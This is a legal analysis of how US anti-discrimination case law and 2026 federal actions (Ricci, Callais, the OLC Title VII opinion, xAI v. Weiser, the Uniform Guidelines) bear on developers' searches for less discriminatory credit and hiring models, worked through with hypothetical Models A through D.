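In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters. The majority started from the premise that the city had rejected the exam results because of race, and that its good intentions did not change this. It then asked whether the city had a lawful excuse. The firefighters argued that fear of disparate impact liability could never excuse disparate treatment or, failing that, could excuse it only if the exam really was unlawful. The city argued that an honest belief that it was avoiding liability should be enough. The majority chose a standard between these positions, borrowed from *Wygant*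 and *Croson*, under which an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act.

The unequal pass rates did not meet that standard, although they were far below the four-fifths threshold. The city would have been liable only if the exams were not job related, or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact. The exam company had analysed both jobs carefully, and the city had never asked for its technical report. The city pointed to three alternatives:

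- The city could have weighted the written and oral parts 30/70 instead of 60/40, which would have let it consider three Black candidates. But it had no evidence that this weighting was equally valid, and changing it might have broken the ban on altering scores.
- It could have rounded scores so that more candidates tied. The majority held that doing this after seeing the results, in order to make minority scores look higher, would break the ban.
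- It could have assessed candidates in simulated job tasks. A consultant had mentioned this briefly, but other testimony indicated that it was not available for that round of promotions.

New Haven needed tested alternatives but had only suggestions. A developer that searches properly has better evidence, such as Model B's performance on records that were not used to build either model. The search can therefore supply the strong basis in evidence that an employer needs before it abandons a selection method because of race. But the search still has to show that the alternative is equally valid, and the dispute between Upstart and its monitor shows how hard that can be.

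### Whether choosing a model resembles discarding results

The Supreme Court majority wrote that Title VII does not stop employers from considering, "before administering" a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The majority also seemed untroubled that the exam company had deliberately included extra minority firefighters when it studied the jobs.

Kim, like Ho and Xiang, emphasises that the firefighters had relied on the exam. Some had studied for months at their own expense, and the city had told them that the results would count. Loan applicants rarely prepare for a particular model, and most don't know which model the lender uses. If a developer picks Model B before the lender scores anyone, no applicant has earned a result that the lender could take away. Kim would apply the same reasoning to a lender that replaces a deployed model for future applicants.

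Parts of the majority's reasoning count against this reading. Before discussing what the firefighters expected, the majority found that the city had acted because of race, and it said only that their injury arose "in part" from those expectations. Choosing between finished models also differs somewhat from designing a test, because a developer sees each model's approval rates by race and may choose on that basis, while an exam designer tries to write fair questions without knowing how candidates will score. Justice Scalia objected to this kind of choice in a separate opinion, writing that an employer that designed its hiring practices to reach the same result as a quota would still be discriminating, "just one step up the chain." He thought that Title VII's disparate impact rules might be unconstitutional because they push employers to do this, a view the Justice Department moved towards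 in June 2026.

Timing still matters. Suppose the lender runs this month's applications through Model A, sees that it would approve 42 percent of Black applicants, and switches to Model B before sending out its decisions. Particular applicants who passed under the announced method then lose their loans because of a racial comparison, much as in New Haven. If the developer instead makes the same comparison on old applications, whose decisions stand, and chooses Model B for next year, no one in the data loses a loan. *Ricci* is good authority for treating these cases differently, though it does not guarantee that the second is lawful. It also interpreted Title VII and left the constitutional question open, so it applies to lenders only by analogy.

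### If the method counts as discrimination

A developer found to have discriminated may still have a defence. According to Kim, Bent thinks that training a hiring model with a race-aware constraint is probably disparate treatment, and that an employer's best defence is that it is voluntary affirmative action. The main precedent is *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), about a company that reserved half the places in a training programme for Black workers. Black workers held 1.83 percent of its skilled craft jobs but made up 39 percent of the local labour force. The Supreme Court upheld the plan because it broke down an old pattern of segregation, did not unnecessarily harm white workers and was temporary.

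Few developers could meet those conditions. A vendor that sells one model to many employers would struggle to show that each employer has a racial imbalance in jobs that were traditionally segregated. The defence also can't justify separate cutoffs on employment tests if Bent is right that the 1991 ban applies even to valid affirmative action plans. It applies only to Title VII claims, so it doesn't help lenders.

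For government bodies, Ho and Xiang rely on the public contracting cases. A city that can prove its own past discrimination may use race to correct it, and the correction should match the harm. In their example, the University of Michigan might find that its preference for the children of alumni, or its segregated past, had cost minority applicants an average of 20 points. It could try to justify the 20 points it used to add to their scores. Measuring the harm gives engineers a number to aim for, whereas most fairness methods leave them to choose the size of the correction.

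Kim doubts that governments will collect evidence of their own wrongdoing, because doing so would expose them to lawsuits. She also thinks a focus on past discrimination misses the main problem with models, which often comes from careless choices of data or target rather than ill will. Ho and Xiang concede part of this. An agency that trains a hiring model on a technology company's records may reproduce the company's bias, but it can't easily claim responsibility for that bias. Their approach has still held up better than a defence based on diversity, because the Harvard decision left room for remedies for identified discrimination.

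### Neutral means with a racial purpose

Kim's defence of choosing between finished models assumes that a neutral method stays neutral even if someone chose it for its racial effects. Courts are divided on this, and most of the recent cases concern selective public schools.

Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, in Fairfax County, Virginia, used to admit students mainly through standardised tests. In 2020, 73 percent of its entering class was Asian American. That year the principal complained that the school did not reflect the county's racial composition, and a school board member demanded action on the low numbers of Black and Hispanic students. In December the board dropped the tests. It reserved about 450 of 550 places for the region's public middle schools, giving each school places equal to 1.5 percent of its eighth-grade class. For the remaining places, it considered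 grades, an essay and factors such as family poverty. The new policy did not mention race, but Asian American students' share of offers fell to 54 percent. They received 56 fewer offers than the year before, although the class had grown by 64.

A group including parents sued, and a federal district judge found that the board had meant to change the school's racial make-up at the expense of Asian American students. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), an appeals court reversed 2–1. Asian American students still made up a larger share of offers than of applicants, so the majority found no disparate impact on them and held that the claim failed whatever the board had intended.

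The Supreme Court declined to review *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* in February 2024. Justice Alito (2024), joined by Justice Thomas, dissented, writing that the appeals court had in effect allowed intentional discrimination "so long as it is not too severe." In his view, the new policy bore more heavily on Asian American applicants because it reduced their chances and improved everyone else's. He imagined a school where 15 percent of students are Black but 10 of the 12 basketball players are. The principal tells the coach that the team has too many Black players, and the coach drops five of them on a neutral-looking excuse. Black students would still hold 42 percent of the places, so he argued that they could not complain under the appeals court's rule.

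The example shows that a group's share of the applicants is a poor test of whether someone harmed it on purpose. But comparing a new policy with the old one is also flawed, because it treats the old policy as the correct baseline. *Justice Alito's Hypocritical and Question-Begging Dissent in the Fairfax County Magnet School* (2024), a post on the blog Dorf on Law, argues that the dissent assumed what it needed to prove. The basketball players seem wronged partly because we assume that the coach first chose them for their ability. Part of the dispute was whether the old tests were an equally good measure of who belonged at Thomas Jefferson.

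If a county replaced Model A with Model B, the two comparisons would lead to opposite conclusions. White people make up 80 percent of the applicants and would receive 83 percent of Model B's approvals, so under the appeals court's rule they would suffer no disparate impact. Under Alito's comparison they would, because their approval rate would fall from 60 to 58.5 percent. If the county had never deployed Model A, there would be no old policy to compare with Model B. A challenger might then use the county's search record to argue that it would otherwise have adopted Model A.

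Appeals courts reached different results on consecutive days in February 2026. On February 2, in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*, Judge Hardiman (2026) wrote for a court that revived a challenge to admissions at four selective high schools. The district automatically admitted qualified applicants from six zip codes, five of which had mostly Black and Hispanic residents. The official whose office picked the zip codes said the office had considered only how few students each one sent to the schools, not race. The court looked instead at why the district wanted a preference. Officials had described their work in terms of racial equity, and a policy document set a goal of raising the Black and Hispanic share of qualified students from 33.8 percent to at least 52 percent. The court concluded that a jury could find both a racial purpose and a racial impact, in which case strict scrutiny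 would apply.

*Sargent* suggests that a public agency can't protect itself just by keeping race data away from its engineers, because a court may look at the purpose of the whole project. The decision also makes the search record riskier. A written standard that requires "a gap at least 2 points smaller" is good evidence of a serious search, but a challenger could present it as a racial target. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reads the decision as forbidding attempts to change a school's racial make-up when places are limited and one student's gain is another's loss. Lenders have more room than schools. If better data let a county approve the extra 120 Black applicants and still approve all 4,800 white applicants whom Model A would have approved, it would be much harder to find anyone harmed by the change.

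The court that decided *Coalition for TJ* applied its rule again when it ruled against parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, on February 3 (Supreme Court docket, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, 2026). The county chooses students for four selective middle schools by lottery, but children at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher test scores to enter it, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026). The Supreme Court agreed on October 19 to hear the parents' appeal, after turning away two similar cases in three years, according to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*. It will decide whether challengers to a neutral policy must show that the group they say it harms received a smaller share of the places than its share of the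 applicants.

In *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, Somin (2026) argues that plaintiffs should not have to show that their group received less than its share, because evidence of an unconstitutional motive already shifts the burden of proof to the government. His wife helped represent the plaintiffs in *Coalition for TJ*. If the justices agree with him, a public agency that chooses Model B for its racial results could face strict scrutiny even though white applicants still receive more than their share of approvals. Private lenders would not face strict scrutiny, but rejected applicants would probably use the same reasoning in disparate treatment claims.

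### Race-blind changes first

A county whose search triggers strict scrutiny has good reason to try the methods in order of risk. It would begin with changes that make sense whatever their racial effect, such as correcting errors in credit files, collecting missing data or predicting actual losses instead of late payments. It would measure the gap after each change and move to a riskier method only if the gap still exceeded its goal. Suppose correcting the files reduces the gap from 18 points to 15, and predicting actual losses then reduces it to 12. The county would record both figures, the model's performance at each stage and why 12 points was still too large.

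That explanation depends on what the county is allowed to aim for. Reducing a disparity is not by itself a compelling interest, so the county would need to prove specific discrimination. Suppose it can show that its loan officers illegally turned away qualified Black applicants in the past, and that Model A, which was trained on their decisions, therefore wrongly rejects about 100 Black applicants a year. Model B would approve 120 more Black applicants than Model A, so Model C would be unnecessary. If Model A wrongly rejected 250, Model B would fall short and the county could argue for Model C. It would probably still lose, because Model C, like Meyn's adjustment to risk scores, also helps people whom the discrimination never affected.

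Ho and Xiang argue that models that ignore race are rarely the least restrictive means, because they rarely offer the best available combination of accuracy and fairness. This is persuasive as engineering, but it doesn't fit the precedents well. Under *Fisher*'s "about as well" standard, the county would have to choose a race-blind model over one that uses race, even if the blind model was slightly less accurate and slightly less fair. It could reject the blind model only if the shortfall was substantial, and it would need measurements to show that.

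An agency in this position should therefore stop at the first method that achieves its lawful goal, even if a riskier one would narrow the gap further. A disparate impact plaintiff would use the same search record to ask why the agency stopped there. The agency's best answer is that an unlawful alternative is not available to it, which is how the *Ricci* majority rejected the proposal to round the scores.

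## How the Supreme Court's 2026 voting rights ruling changes the argument

A plaintiff who finds a fairer model in a developer's search record still has to persuade a court that the model counts as an alternative. In April 2026, in a dispute over congressional districts, the Supreme Court set strict conditions for what counts as one. Within six weeks, the Justice Department had applied those conditions to hiring.

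### Louisiana's two maps

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids voting rules that result in a racial group having less opportunity than other voters to elect representatives of its choice. For forty years, courts applied it to electoral maps using the test from *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986). Plaintiffs first had to show that a minority group could form the majority in another reasonably drawn district, usually by submitting a map that included one.

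About a third of Louisiana's residents are Black. After the 2020 census the state drew six congressional districts, only one of them with a Black majority, and a federal judge found in 2022 that this probably violated section 2. The legislature expected the judge to impose a map under which a Republican incumbent would lose her seat, so it drew its own map with a second majority-Black district, which ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. Other plaintiffs then challenged that map as a racial gerrymander, arguing that the state had sorted voters by race.

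In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down the second map by six votes to three. Justice Alito wrote for the majority that complying with section 2 can be a compelling interest, but only where section 2, correctly read, requires the state to use race. The majority read section 2 more narrowly than the judge had in 2022, and under that reading Louisiana had never needed the second district. The state lost even though it had been trying to satisfy a federal court, which the majority called understandable.

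A public agency could end up in the same position. Suppose a judge finds that a county's use of Model A probably violates disparate impact law, and the county switches to Model B to comply. If a higher court later reads the statute more narrowly, the county will have changed models for a racial reason when the statute did not require it. Whether that triggers strict scrutiny depends on how the justices treat race-neutral means adopted for a racial purpose, which is the issue in the Montgomery County schools case.

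### What an alternative map must show

The majority narrowed section 2 partly by changing what a plaintiff must prove with a map. Whoever draws that map now "cannot use race as a districting criterion". The majority reasoned that a state would violate the Constitution by drawing a map based on race, so its failure to adopt such a map is no sign of wrongdoing.

A plaintiff's map must also meet all of the state's legitimate goals "just as well" as the state's own map. These include political goals, because the Court held in 2019 that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. If a state wants an incumbent to win by a certain margin, the plaintiff's map must produce that margin. The plaintiffs in the 2022 case had left every incumbent living in her own district, but their preferred map put Representative Julia Letlow in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats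 as Republicans. The majority said that a map does not protect an incumbent who will lose under it.

The idea comes from cases in which plaintiffs accused a state of sorting voters by race and the state replied that it had sorted them by party. Where race and party are closely correlated, the same district lines fit both explanations. In *Easley v. Cromartie* (2001), known as *Cromartie II*, the Court rejected such a claim because the plaintiffs had not shown that the legislature could have reached its political goals in other ways that were "comparably consistent" with traditional principles, such as compactness, and produced greater racial balance. In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the Court observed that any plaintiff with a strong case has every incentive to produce an alternative map, since software can easily control for party. A year later it said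 that the lack of such a map could nearly decide a case.

In those cases, an alternative map was evidence of motive. If the legislature could have won the same seats without the racial pattern, party does not explain the pattern, but race might. In *Callais*, the majority required such a map under a statute about results, and replaced "comparably" with "just as well". This is stricter than the test when a government uses race, where the government loses if a neutral policy would work "about as well".

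The majority thought the requirement fair because experts can now use computers to generate thousands or millions of maps, and they produced more than two million in litigation over Alabama's districts. The Supreme Court concluded that if a map exists that meets every goal with greater racial balance, a plaintiff can easily find it. This is much less true of scoring models, because a lender's application records are not public, unlike census figures and election results.

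### Rejected maps and rejected models

The majority compared districting to running an algorithm. The mapmaker sets the number of districts and the permitted differences in population, then adds any other lawful criteria the legislature wants. Minority voters are entitled only to whatever chance of electing their candidate results from those settings.

The majority then imagined a state whose algorithm produces many maps with majority-minority districts. The state rejects all of them, eliminates every such district and cannot give a legitimate reason. In that case the inference of racial motive is strong, and a court may hold the state liable without having to determine what the legislators were thinking.

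This hypothetical is the closest judicial analogue to a developer's rejected models, because the evidence is a set of options that the defendant's own neutral process produced and the defendant rejected. Suppose the owner of Model A retrains it 300 times without race data, and all 300 versions meet the owner's performance standard. In 270 of them, the selection-rate gap is below 12 points. The owner knows this but deploys Model A, with its 18-point gap, and can't explain the choice. A version picked at random would have had a 90% chance of a gap below 12 points. The owner may have an innocent reason, but a court could fairly ask for it.

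The comparison depends on how common the fairer models are. If only 4 of the 300 had smaller gaps, the owner's failure to choose one would be weak evidence, although a single suitable alternative can be enough in disparate impact law. The inference also depends on what the decision-maker knew. A legislature usually knows roughly where minority voters live, but a developer that compares its models only on accuracy doesn't know which ones have smaller gaps.

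The hypothetical also does not require anyone to generate alternatives. A state that draws one map by hand has no rejected maps of its own to explain, although a plaintiff might generate some. The passage therefore supports a duty to give reasons for a choice more than a duty to search. It is also only an illustration that the Court did not need to decide Louisiana's case, and it concerns a state rather than a company. Still, it makes the written reasons in the search record more valuable for a developer that does search, because the inference arises only when nobody can explain the rejection.

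### Justice Kagan's dissent

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, argued that the majority had brought back a test Congress had rejected. In 1980 the Court had read section 2 to require proof of discriminatory intent. Private plaintiffs filed 60 suits over diluted votes in the year before that ruling and 10 in the year after. Congress responded in 1982 by amending section 2 so that liability depends on results.

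She imagined a circular county in the middle of a state. The county is 90 percent Black and forms one of the state's six congressional districts, while the rest of the state is 90 percent white. Black residents vote mainly for Democrats and white residents mainly for Republicans. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and adds each slice to a mostly white district, so that Black voters can no longer elect anyone they prefer. Under the *Gingles* test, this would have been a clear violation. After *Callais*, the state can say that it wanted six safe Republican seats. No map with a majority-Black district will provide them, so no alternative can serve the state's goal "just as well".

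A defendant that is allowed to define its goals in enough detail can defeat every alternative this way. A lender could say that its goal was to approve exactly the people whom Model A approves. Kagan expected states to invent such goals freely, for example by claiming that they wanted to keep the core of an old district intact. A court in a case about a model could limit the problem by asking whether the goal matters to the business and whether the defendant held it before the dispute began. A dated standard in the search record would help answer the second question.

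Kagan also objected to the majority's new requirement that plaintiffs show Black and white voters differ in ways that party does not explain. She argued that most voters express their differences through party, so controlling for party removes the differences the analysis is supposed to measure. Credit cases raise a similar dispute over whether income explains Model A's gap or is part of what the plaintiff is challenging.

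The majority was responding to a real difficulty, because in a state where most Black voters are Democrats, a map that hurts Democrats will hurt Black voters whatever the mapmakers intended. Under a results test, a party that cannot challenge a partisan map directly could challenge it as a racial one. Louisiana's 250-mile district also shows how the old test could lead a state to draw lines by race.

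The majority and Kagan disagreed most deeply about Congress's power. The Fifteenth Amendment forbids only purposeful discrimination in voting, and Congress may enforce it by "appropriate legislation". In the majority's view, a ban on "mere disparate impact" enforces a right the amendment does not contain. Section 2 can therefore reach only cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, although a court need not formally find intent. Kagan answered that the Court ruled in 1980 that Congress could ban discriminatory effects, and reaffirmed this in 2023, because neutral rules can hide a racial purpose or prolong the effects of earlier discrimination. The majority denied that it was requiring proof of intent, but Kagan doubted that lower courts would read the opinion that way.

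### Alabama's map

The Supreme Court's unsigned order of June 2 in *Allen v. Milligan* (2026) shows how demanding the new conditions are. A federal district court had blocked Alabama's congressional map after an 11-day trial with 51 witnesses, and blocked it again after *Callais*. The justices put the second ruling on hold because they thought Alabama was likely to win. The plaintiffs' alternative map was worse than the state's at keeping the Gulf Coast together and keeping incumbents out of each other's districts. The order italicized "all" in describing the goals an alternative must meet, so meeting some goals does not make up for falling short on others.

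The district court had also found that Alabama discriminated on purpose, because a court had told the legislature to draw a second district in which Black voters could elect their candidate and the legislature refused. The majority thought the district court had mistaken a legal disagreement for racial hostility. They added that the district court should have denied relief on this claim too unless the plaintiffs' map performed "just as well". Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued that *Callais* had left claims of intentional discrimination unchanged.

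If courts applied that part of the order to scoring models, a plaintiff with an official's email admitting a racial motive might still have to build a better model to win. Under *Feeney*, an alternative is one of several kinds of evidence of purpose. The Supreme Court has not extended the requirement beyond districting, and the order lasts only while Alabama pursues its appeals.

### From districting to hiring

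The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on Title VII a week after the Alabama order, in reply to a question the EEOC chair had asked in February. The office quoted the order's sentence about the tension between vote-dilution claims and "our colorblind Constitution", but replaced the references to voting with bracketed references to disparate impact and Title VII.

Its main argument is about pressure. Nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that can lose a lawsuit over a disparity has a reason to choose its requirements by their racial results. The government may not discriminate by race, and so, the office argues, it may not push employers into doing so. The office also considers a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It concludes that disparate impact law is constitutional only as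 a way to detect hidden intent, which is how the *Callais* majority read section 2. It therefore places three limits on liability:

- **Business necessity.** The employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school diplomas are related to the job, and would allow liability only for practices with no plausible connection to it.
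- **Causation.** From the first complaint onward, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- **Alternatives.** The plaintiff must prove that another practice would have less disparate impact and serve the employer's goals "just as well", taking cost and other burdens into account.

The office adds that an alternative fails if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". An employer that refuses an alternative with no downside may well want the disparity, but if the alternative costs more or works less well, the employer more likely refused it for that reason. This is sound reasoning about motive. But if the alternatives step exists to prevent avoidable harm, as *Griggs* suggests, the employer's motive matters less, and a court would ask whether, for example, saving $500 by turning down a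 fairer test is a good enough reason to exclude people.

The first limit is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court struck down a high school diploma requirement that Duke Power could not connect to job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain why the justices were suspicious, but they accepted the lower courts' finding that the company had no discriminatory intent, and wrote that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation."

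### Whether the reasoning carries over

Congress passed section 2 to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, so the majority could use what that amendment forbids to limit section 2. But Congress regulates private employers mainly under its power over interstate commerce, which doesn't depend on anyone having violated the Constitution. The majority's argument about enforcement power therefore gives private employers little help. It could matter more to public employers, because Congress relied on its power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment when it extended Title VII to state and local governments in 1972.

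Defenders of the opinion can answer that it doesn't depend on enforcement power, because equal protection limits Congress whichever power it uses. Justice Kennedy raised a similar worry about quotas in *Inclusive Communities*. This is a better argument, but it requires showing that the law pushes employers to treat people differently by race. An employer that drops a useless diploma requirement treats every applicant alike afterwards. The office would still object if the employer dropped the requirement to change the racial balance, and the Montgomery County case may show whether a majority of the justices agrees.

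The wording of the statutes also differs. Judges wrote the test that requires an alternative map and can revise it, whereas Congress put the alternatives step into Title VII itself and did not mention intent there. The office relies on *Wards Cove* for the words "equally effective" without discussing the cutoff date Congress used to exclude that decision, though *Watson* still gives that wording some support.

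However, critics cannot rely on the text alone. Congress had amended section 2 specifically to make results matter, and the Supreme Court still narrowed it to avoid a constitutional problem. The same justices could do this to Title VII, though they would have less room to do so. Section 2's phrase "less opportunity than other members of the electorate" doesn't specify what opportunity the others have, and the majority based its reading on that omission. Title VII's phrase "causes a disparate impact" is harder to read as a reference to motive.

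Plaintiffs in employment cases also have an advantage that voters lack. A state may draw districts for almost any purpose that the Constitution does not forbid, but an employer must defend a practice as "job related for the position in question", so it could not defeat an alternative by inventing a goal unrelated to the job.

The opinion does not bind courts. It gives the EEOC the executive branch's reading of Title VII, which will affect the agency's guidance and the cases it brings. Private applicants can still sue, and a judge may adopt all, part or none of the office's reading. The opinion cites a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which an agency's interpretation of a statute is permissible only if it is the best one, and courts decide which is best.

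### Model B under the new conditions

Neither *Callais* nor the Title VII opinion governs lending, but if courts applied the same conditions to lending, a case against the owner of Model A could become much harder. Whether Model B satisfies the race-blind condition depends on how the plaintiff's expert found it.

| How the expert finds an alternative | Race used to build it | Race used to choose it | Likely result |
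|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains many times without race data and reports every model's gap | No | No | Probably passes |
| Retrains many times without race data and picks the smallest gap | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Trains with a fairness penalty | Yes | Perhaps | Fails |
| Sets separate cutoffs by race, as in Model C | Yes | Perhaps | Fails |

The condition can't forbid all attention to race. In the majority's own hypothetical, someone has to check the racial make-up of the districts to know that the rejected maps had majority-minority districts. Kagan complained that the majority never explained what it meant by "use" and noted that the Court had refused to require race-blind maps when Alabama asked for them in 2023. On the most workable reading, an expert may measure a model's results by race but not use race to build it.

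Picking one model out of thousands for its racial results is harder to classify. The majority imposed the condition because a state could not lawfully have made the map the same way, so the answer depends on whether a public agency may choose between finished models by their racial gaps. An expert can largely avoid the question by fixing her procedure in advance, running it without race data and reporting the gaps of all the acceptable models. Her evidence would then resemble the majority's hypothetical. But she would have to give up most of the efficient search methods, including adversarial debiasing, Gillis and colleagues' exact search, and the penalised small models that Cen and colleagues propose for plaintiffs.

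Model B is less likely to meet the requirement of equal effectiveness. If the lender's goal is to limit its losses, Model B serves that goal less well because it leads to more defaults. The plaintiff could reply that the difference is smaller than the sampling error, but that reply fails under the office's approach, where even a debatable loss of effectiveness is enough to reject the alternative. The opposite rule applies to a government defending a racial preference, which bears the burden of proof, so unresolved doubt counts against it.

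A less ambitious alternative might do better. Suppose retraining without race data produces Model D, another invented example:

| | Model A | Model B | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,680 (58.5%) | 4,740 (59.25%) |
| Black applicants approved | 840 (42%) | 960 (48%) | 900 (45%) |
| Selection-rate gap | 18 points | 10.5 points | 14.25 points |
| AUC | 0.780 | 0.779 | 0.781 |
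| Defaults among approved borrowers | 282 | 293 | 281 |

Model D appears to meet both conditions, though with a smaller improvement. Such models are realistic, since Laufer and colleagues found some that were both fairer and slightly more useful. But Model D approves at least 60 people whom Model A rejects, and the lender does not know whether they would have repaid. The figure of 281 defaults is therefore partly an estimate, which the lender could call debatable. An employer could say the same of any alternative hiring model, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. Taken literally, the office's rule would let a defendant dispute almost any alternative that selects different people.

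Better data could reduce the doubt. The lender might have records from a period when it approved more applicants, or it could approve a small random sample of the applicants Model A rejects and see who repays. A plaintiff can ask for the old records, but only the lender can run the experiment, and it would have to do so long before a trial. The standard of proof therefore makes the developer's own search for a less discriminatory model more important as evidence, but it also gives the developer less reason to search.

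### The Justice Department's case against Colorado

The Justice Department had already used the argument about pressure against a law on AI. On April 9, 2026, xAI, the maker of the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general over the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which the legislature has since repealed. The United States joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24, five days before *Callais*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first step in court to limit states' power to regulate AI.

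The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces part of the department's complaint, in which the department argued that the law's attempt to prevent discrimination was itself race-conscious and discriminatory. The law required deployers to monitor their systems for the risk of unlawful differential treatment and take corrective action before any court had found a violation. The department reasoned that some disparities are inevitable, so deployers who feared liability would adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared. It wrote that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance."

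The argument's weak point is the step from monitoring to calibration. A deployer that finds a disparity can correct faulty data or remove an irrelevant input, and a duty of reasonable care does not require equal results. Upstart's monitor, for example, searched for alternatives but rejected most of those it found. The department could reply that a cautious company will aim for no disparity at all if the law doesn't state how much is acceptable. That is a fair criticism of a vague law, but it is weaker against a law that requires developers to compare models, record the results and explain their choice without requiring them to eliminate the disparity.

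xAI's own equal protection claim concerned the law's exemption for discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that, with this exemption, Colorado had written discrimination into the statute. Colorado could answer that the exemption only left such programmes outside one state law, and that federal law still applied to them. But a law that permits or forbids the same treatment depending on its racial purpose raises a harder equal protection question than a law that only requires testing.

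No court has ruled on these arguments. On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended the deadlines in the case and barred Colorado from enforcing the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in that legislative session, while xAI seeks a preliminary injunction. The bar covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the law or its replacement. In mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket showed no such request, and its latest entry was a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2.

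## What the law requires developers to record as of late 2026

No federal statute requires a company to look for a less discriminatory alternative before it uses a model. The closest federal rule dates from 1978, covers only employment, and applies to the employer that uses a test, not to the company that wrote it. Four agencies issued the rule jointly, and by late October 2026 none of them still supported it.

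### What the Uniform Guidelines ask employers to do

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations, contain the rule, as well as the four-fifths rule. They apply to any test or other procedure used as a basis for an employment decision, which would include a hiring model. When a procedure has an adverse impact, the employer should normally validate it, meaning gather evidence that it measures or predicts job performance.

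Under Section 3B, if two procedures serve the employer's interest and are "substantially equally valid", the employer "should use the procedure which has been demonstrated to have the lesser adverse impact". The employer's validity study should therefore include "an investigation of suitable alternative selection procedures".

This is an instruction to search, but only where there is an adverse impact and only with "a reasonable effort". An employer that has made the effort and shown that its test is valid may keep using the test until the validity study needs updating. If someone later shows the employer another procedure, with evidence that it has less adverse impact and is valid for the same job, the employer should investigate that too. Black and colleagues propose a similar duty, with a reasonable search first and then a chance for an outsider to produce something better.

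The investigation also covers other ways of using the same procedure. An employer can rank applicants by a model's scores and hire from the top, or use the scores only to screen out people below a minimum. If ranking has the greater adverse impact, the employer needs evidence that specifically supports ranking. A developer that compares only finished models could miss this kind of alternative because it doesn't involve a new model.

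Under the guidelines, employers should keep information on how their procedures affect each race, sex and ethnic group, though a large employer may use a sample. A validation report should identify the alternatives the employer investigated, give the available evidence of their impact, and describe the investigation's scope, method, findings and conclusions. The guidelines mark these items "essential", so an agency will treat a report missing any of them as incomplete unless the employer can show that the information was beyond its control or irrelevant.

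Keeping no impact data is also risky. If an employer has fewer workers from a group than the labour market would suggest, an agency may infer from the missing data that the employer's selection process has an adverse impact.

Two of the technical standards apply well to machine learning. In one, the agencies warned that an employer that studies many procedures and relies on the few that did best will tend to overstate how well those predict, since some succeeded by chance. They suggested large samples or cross-validation as safeguards. The other concerns large samples, in which even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. The agencies said they would look closely at a procedure with a low correlation and a large adverse impact, however significant the result. A vendor with millions of records could easily have a model that fits this description.

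Nearly all of these instructions are for the "user", the employer or other body that makes the decision. A test publisher has a professional obligation to supply evidence of validity, but the user remains responsible for compliance and should make sure before buying a test that it can get this evidence. Sales literature and testimonials don't count as evidence of validity. The agencies expected large employers or test developers to study whether a group's lower scores reflect poorer work, because such studies need many employees in the same job. But the guidelines apply only to those whom federal employment discrimination law already covers, which leaves out many developers.

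### Whether the guidelines still stand

In its June 2026 opinion on Title VII, the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledged that the guidelines were "still in effect today" but concluded that their validation rules were unlawful. It counted 34 essential items for one type of study and argued that no such study is necessary for tests that the law should presume to be job related. The opinion does not single out section 3B, but the investigation of alternatives is part of the validity study and its record is among the essential items, so an agency that cannot demand the study has little basis for demanding the investigation.

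The office also noted that the guidelines require validation only where there is adverse impact, but an employer often can't know whether there is any until it has compared results by race. The same circularity would affect any duty triggered by a disparity. In the office's view, the guidelines therefore bring race into the evaluation of almost every employment practice. That is true, but courts have rarely objected to measuring results by race when nothing more is done.

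The agencies then began to withdraw from the guidelines. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) dates the change to July 31 and predicts little practical effect on private employers. Federal agencies must still hire with job-related, professionally developed procedures.

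In August, the Labor Department published a rule repealing its regulations implementing an executive order on federal contractors that President Trump had revoked in January 2025. According to HR Daily Advisor (2026), the repeal took effect on October 26 and removed the guidelines. The EEOC has its own copy of the guidelines elsewhere in the federal regulations, so the publication is mistaken in describing the repealed regulations as the only ones that contained them.

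The EEOC's copy of the guidelines matters most to private employers. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the agency's regulatory agenda includes rescinding the interpretive parts. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that an agenda states what an agency intends and doesn't change the law. Sending the proposal to the White House in the autumn, which Law360 reported, didn't change the law either. Still, the EEOC is unlikely to enforce a rule after the Justice Department has told it that the rule is unconstitutional.

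On October 28 the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, effective immediately. It said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response to the guidance. Likewise, repealing an instruction to search for less discriminatory alternatives does not forbid employers or developers from searching for them.

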